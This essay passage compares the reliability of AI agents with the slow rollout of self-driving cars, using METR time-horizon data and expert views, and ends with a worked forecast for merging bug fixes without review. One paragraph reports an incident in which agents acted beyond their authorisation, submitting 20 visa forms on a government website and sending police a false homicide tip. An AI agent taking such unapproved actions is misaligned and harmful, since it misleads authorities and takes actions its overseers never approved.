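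Naam argues that the group's forecasts were already far from reality. At an 80% chance of success, the task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's. Comparing different kinds of task inflates these ratios, as it does Naam's comparison with METR's data. But the scenario is about AI doing the work of AI companies, so those companies' internal tasks test it more fairly than a benchmark would.

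### Reasons to expect agents to follow driving

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on driving software for five years, said in an October 2025 interview that the gap between demonstration and product was very large for self-driving. He had taken a flawless ride in a Waymo car around Palo Alto about a decade earlier. He described the work since then as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%. His team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

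Under Karpathy's rule, each nine of reliability takes a constant time, which means the failure rate falls exponentially. The rule can therefore be compared directly with METR's trend. On GPT-5's success curve, cutting the odds of failing a given task tenfold requires a time horizon about 17 times as long, or 4.1 doublings. That takes 15 months at the recent pace and 28 months at the pace since 2019. Agents therefore also gain nines at a steady rate, but they do so faster than Tesla only if the recent pace continues. They need fewer nines than driving does only where mistakes do little harm. Karpathy thinks production software often resembles driving in this respect, because one bad change can expose millions of people's data.

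Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars since before the 2018 boom, compares the mood of the AI and self-driving industries in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (2025). In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans. Lee recalls being excited because he thought large-scale service was close. More than eight years later, Waymo's whole fleet was about 6% of that size.

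The comparison with driving was a good warning about agents doing ordinary jobs in 2025, but it has done worse as a forecast of capability. No company opened a driverless service to the general public in the 22 months after the minivan announcement, whereas the best measured software horizon went from under an hour to about 40 hours in the 22 months after Lee's article. The businesses also differ, because a taxi company saves nothing on drivers until it can remove them, while a coding agent that fails half the time can still be worth paying for if an engineer checks its work.

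Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, offered a more general explanation in a 2023 reply to Christiano. In his account, when people see that a technology will soon overcome the main obstacle to some use, they expect that use to follow. Once the obstacle is gone, they discover many smaller problems it had hidden. Another reader gave the example of the steam engine, which inventors patented and modified for about a century before it came into wide use in boats.

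Developers of both technologies have repeatedly solved one problem and then run into another. Waymo's cars learned to drive in traffic and then had trouble with construction zones and dark traffic lights. Computer-use agents learned to click accurately and then lost track of their instructions. Suppose five such problems remain and each has an 80% chance of being solved within a year. If the problems are independent, the chance of solving all five is only 33%. But a better model may solve several at once, which would bring the chance closer to 80%. Such general improvements seem more common for language-model agents than they were for cars, which needed separate data and testing for conditions such as construction zones or snow.

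Barak also expected AI to serve as an increasingly sophisticated assistant well before it could replace a worker outright. That closely matches how people used agents in 2025 and 2026.

### Reasons to expect agents to differ

Christiano, who lost his own bets on driverless cars, warned against drawing too much from one example. He argued that driving is unusual even for people. Most minutes are easy, and drivers mainly need to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Software engineers can write tests, think for an hour and revise, instead of making a long series of snap judgments. In many jobs the exceptional moments matter because they offer opportunities, and missing one is rarely a disaster.

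He is right about the tasks, but time to check its work helps an agent only if the agent uses it well. Agents often overlook signs of their own mistakes, as they did in Wang and colleagues' failed runs, so the chance to revise helps them less than it helps a careful programmer. Christiano himself expected the gap he had underestimated in driving to appear throughout machine learning.

Self-driving cars also have less computing power available than AI agents do. A reader of Christiano's post estimated that Tesla's driving chip used 36 watts, or 0.36 kilowatt-hours over a ten-hour drive, about 0.7% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. Ten times as much computing would take nearly 7% of the car's range, and a hundred times as much would take most of it. The car also has to react within a fraction of a second, while agents run in data centers and can work on a hard problem for hours. Mowshowitz quotes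 a remark by Peter Wildeford that AI companies may use something like 10,000 times as much computing with their own models as outside users do.

This is a good reason to expect agents to improve faster than self-driving cars, but it doesn't affect how reliable agents need to be. Cars also faced obstacles other than the limit.

Insiders' opinions also differed between the two fields. People working on driverless cars had been more pessimistic than Christiano, but the AI researchers he most respected thought his 2023 forecast for AI was too low. He had given a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts.

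This evidence is weaker than it seems. Christiano chose whom to respect, and researchers who expect rapid progress are more likely to work on advanced AI. Insiders have also erred in both directions. Altman and Amodei expected progress too early in ordinary work, while Cotra and METR's staff expected it too late in software horizons and research speed. Anyone using insider opinion therefore has to check exactly what the insider was forecasting.

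### Which uses of agents resemble driving

Driving is hard to automate because mistakes can be irreversible, they happen fast, and nobody else can catch them. Some uses of AI agents have all these features and others have none.

| Use of an agent | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Time to catch it | Resemblance to driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disconnecting hospital computers during a cyberattack | Not the harm to patients | Seconds | Strong |
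| Sending payments or official forms without approval | Often not | None, once sent | Strong |
| Releasing code to a live service without review | Usually, except for leaked or lost data | Minutes to hours | Moderate |
| Drafting code for an engineer to approve | Yes | Days | Weak |
| Searching overnight for a faster version of a program | Yes, by keeping the best version | Hours | Weak |

Anthropic has already had failures of the second kind. AI Forecast Ledger summarizes the company's October 2026 report on unintended actions by its agents, which included submitting 20 visa forms on a US government website and sending Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet, which is like narrowing a car's operational design domain. This restriction makes the agent safer without making it more capable.

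Companies can often arrange to catch an agent's mistakes before they do much harm. A bank can hold an agent's payments for an hour while a second system checks them, and a software company can release a change to 1% of users first. Nobody can hold a car in the middle of a junction while someone reviews its decision. Forecasts based on driving will therefore be too pessimistic for any use where a delay does little harm. They fit better where delay is harmful, as it is during a cyberattack.

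A job can be hard for AI even if it has little in common with driving. Writing a research report is slow work in which mistakes can be undone, yet models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard in Hong's trial. The obstacle there is judgment, and the comparison with driving is of little use for predicting how long judgment will remain an obstacle.

### A worked forecast for unreviewed bug fixes

One possible use of an AI agent is to fix bugs in a company's software and merge the fixes without anyone reading them. In this example, each bug would take a developer new to the code about an hour to fix, and a fix counts as a success if a maintainer would have accepted it.

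Let *t* be the length of the task, *p* the required success rate, and *g* the gap between test and field, meaning how many times longer a benchmark task would have to be to be as hard as the real one. Rearranging METR's success curve gives the benchmark horizon the agent needs:

required horizon = *g* × *t* × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

With GPT-5's slope, *β* = 0.81, requiring a 95% success rate multiplies the horizon an agent needs by 38. If *g* is 3, the agent needs a horizon of about 114 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, which is about 1.5 doublings short.

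The table uses two values of *g*, 3 and 33. METR's study of maintainers implies roughly 3, and 33 is Naam's ratio for OpenAI. The doubling times are 3.6 months, the recent pace, and 6.8 months, the pace from 2019 to early 2025.

| Required success rate | *g* = 3, fast | *g* = 3, slow | *g* = 33, fast | *g* = 33, slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | Already met | Already met | Spring 2027 | End of 2027 |
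| 95% | Early 2027 | Summer 2027 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| 99% | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| 99.9% | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 | Spring 2030 | Mid-2033 |

A reasonable middle case is a gap of 10 and a doubling time of 5 months, about the rate at which OpenAI's internal 50% horizon grew in 2026. Agents would then reach 95% in early 2028 and 99% in spring 2029. For an internal tool, 95% might be enough, but a company handling customers' money would want at least 99%.

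The rate of improvement is the most worrying assumption. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon doubled only about every 19 months, and at that rate agents wouldn't reach 95% until late 2031. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes, which implies a flatter curve than GPT-5's. Using Opus 4.6's slope delays the middle case by about 9 months at 95% and 15 months at 99%. Estimates for 99.9% are little more than guesses, since nobody has measured agents anywhere near that level.

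The same formula shows how much the driving comparison depends on required reliability. Human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, or roughly every 8,800 hours at 30 mph, which is about 99.99% reliability per hour. If an unreviewed bug fix had to be as reliable as an hour of human driving, the middle case would move from early 2028 to about September 2032.

Automatic checks make the date earlier. If tests and a gradual release catch four out of five bad fixes before they do harm, the agent needs to succeed only 75% of the time for 95% of its attempts to end harmlessly. In the middle case, that requires a horizon of 39 hours, which GPT-6 Astra already has. The gap of 10 may be slightly generous, because the curve through OpenAI's October results gives only about 63% for one-hour tasks. Four out of five is probably generous too, since maintainers often reject fixes over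 faults that tests miss. If the checks catch only half of the bad fixes, the agent needs a 90% success rate, which it would reach around July 2027.
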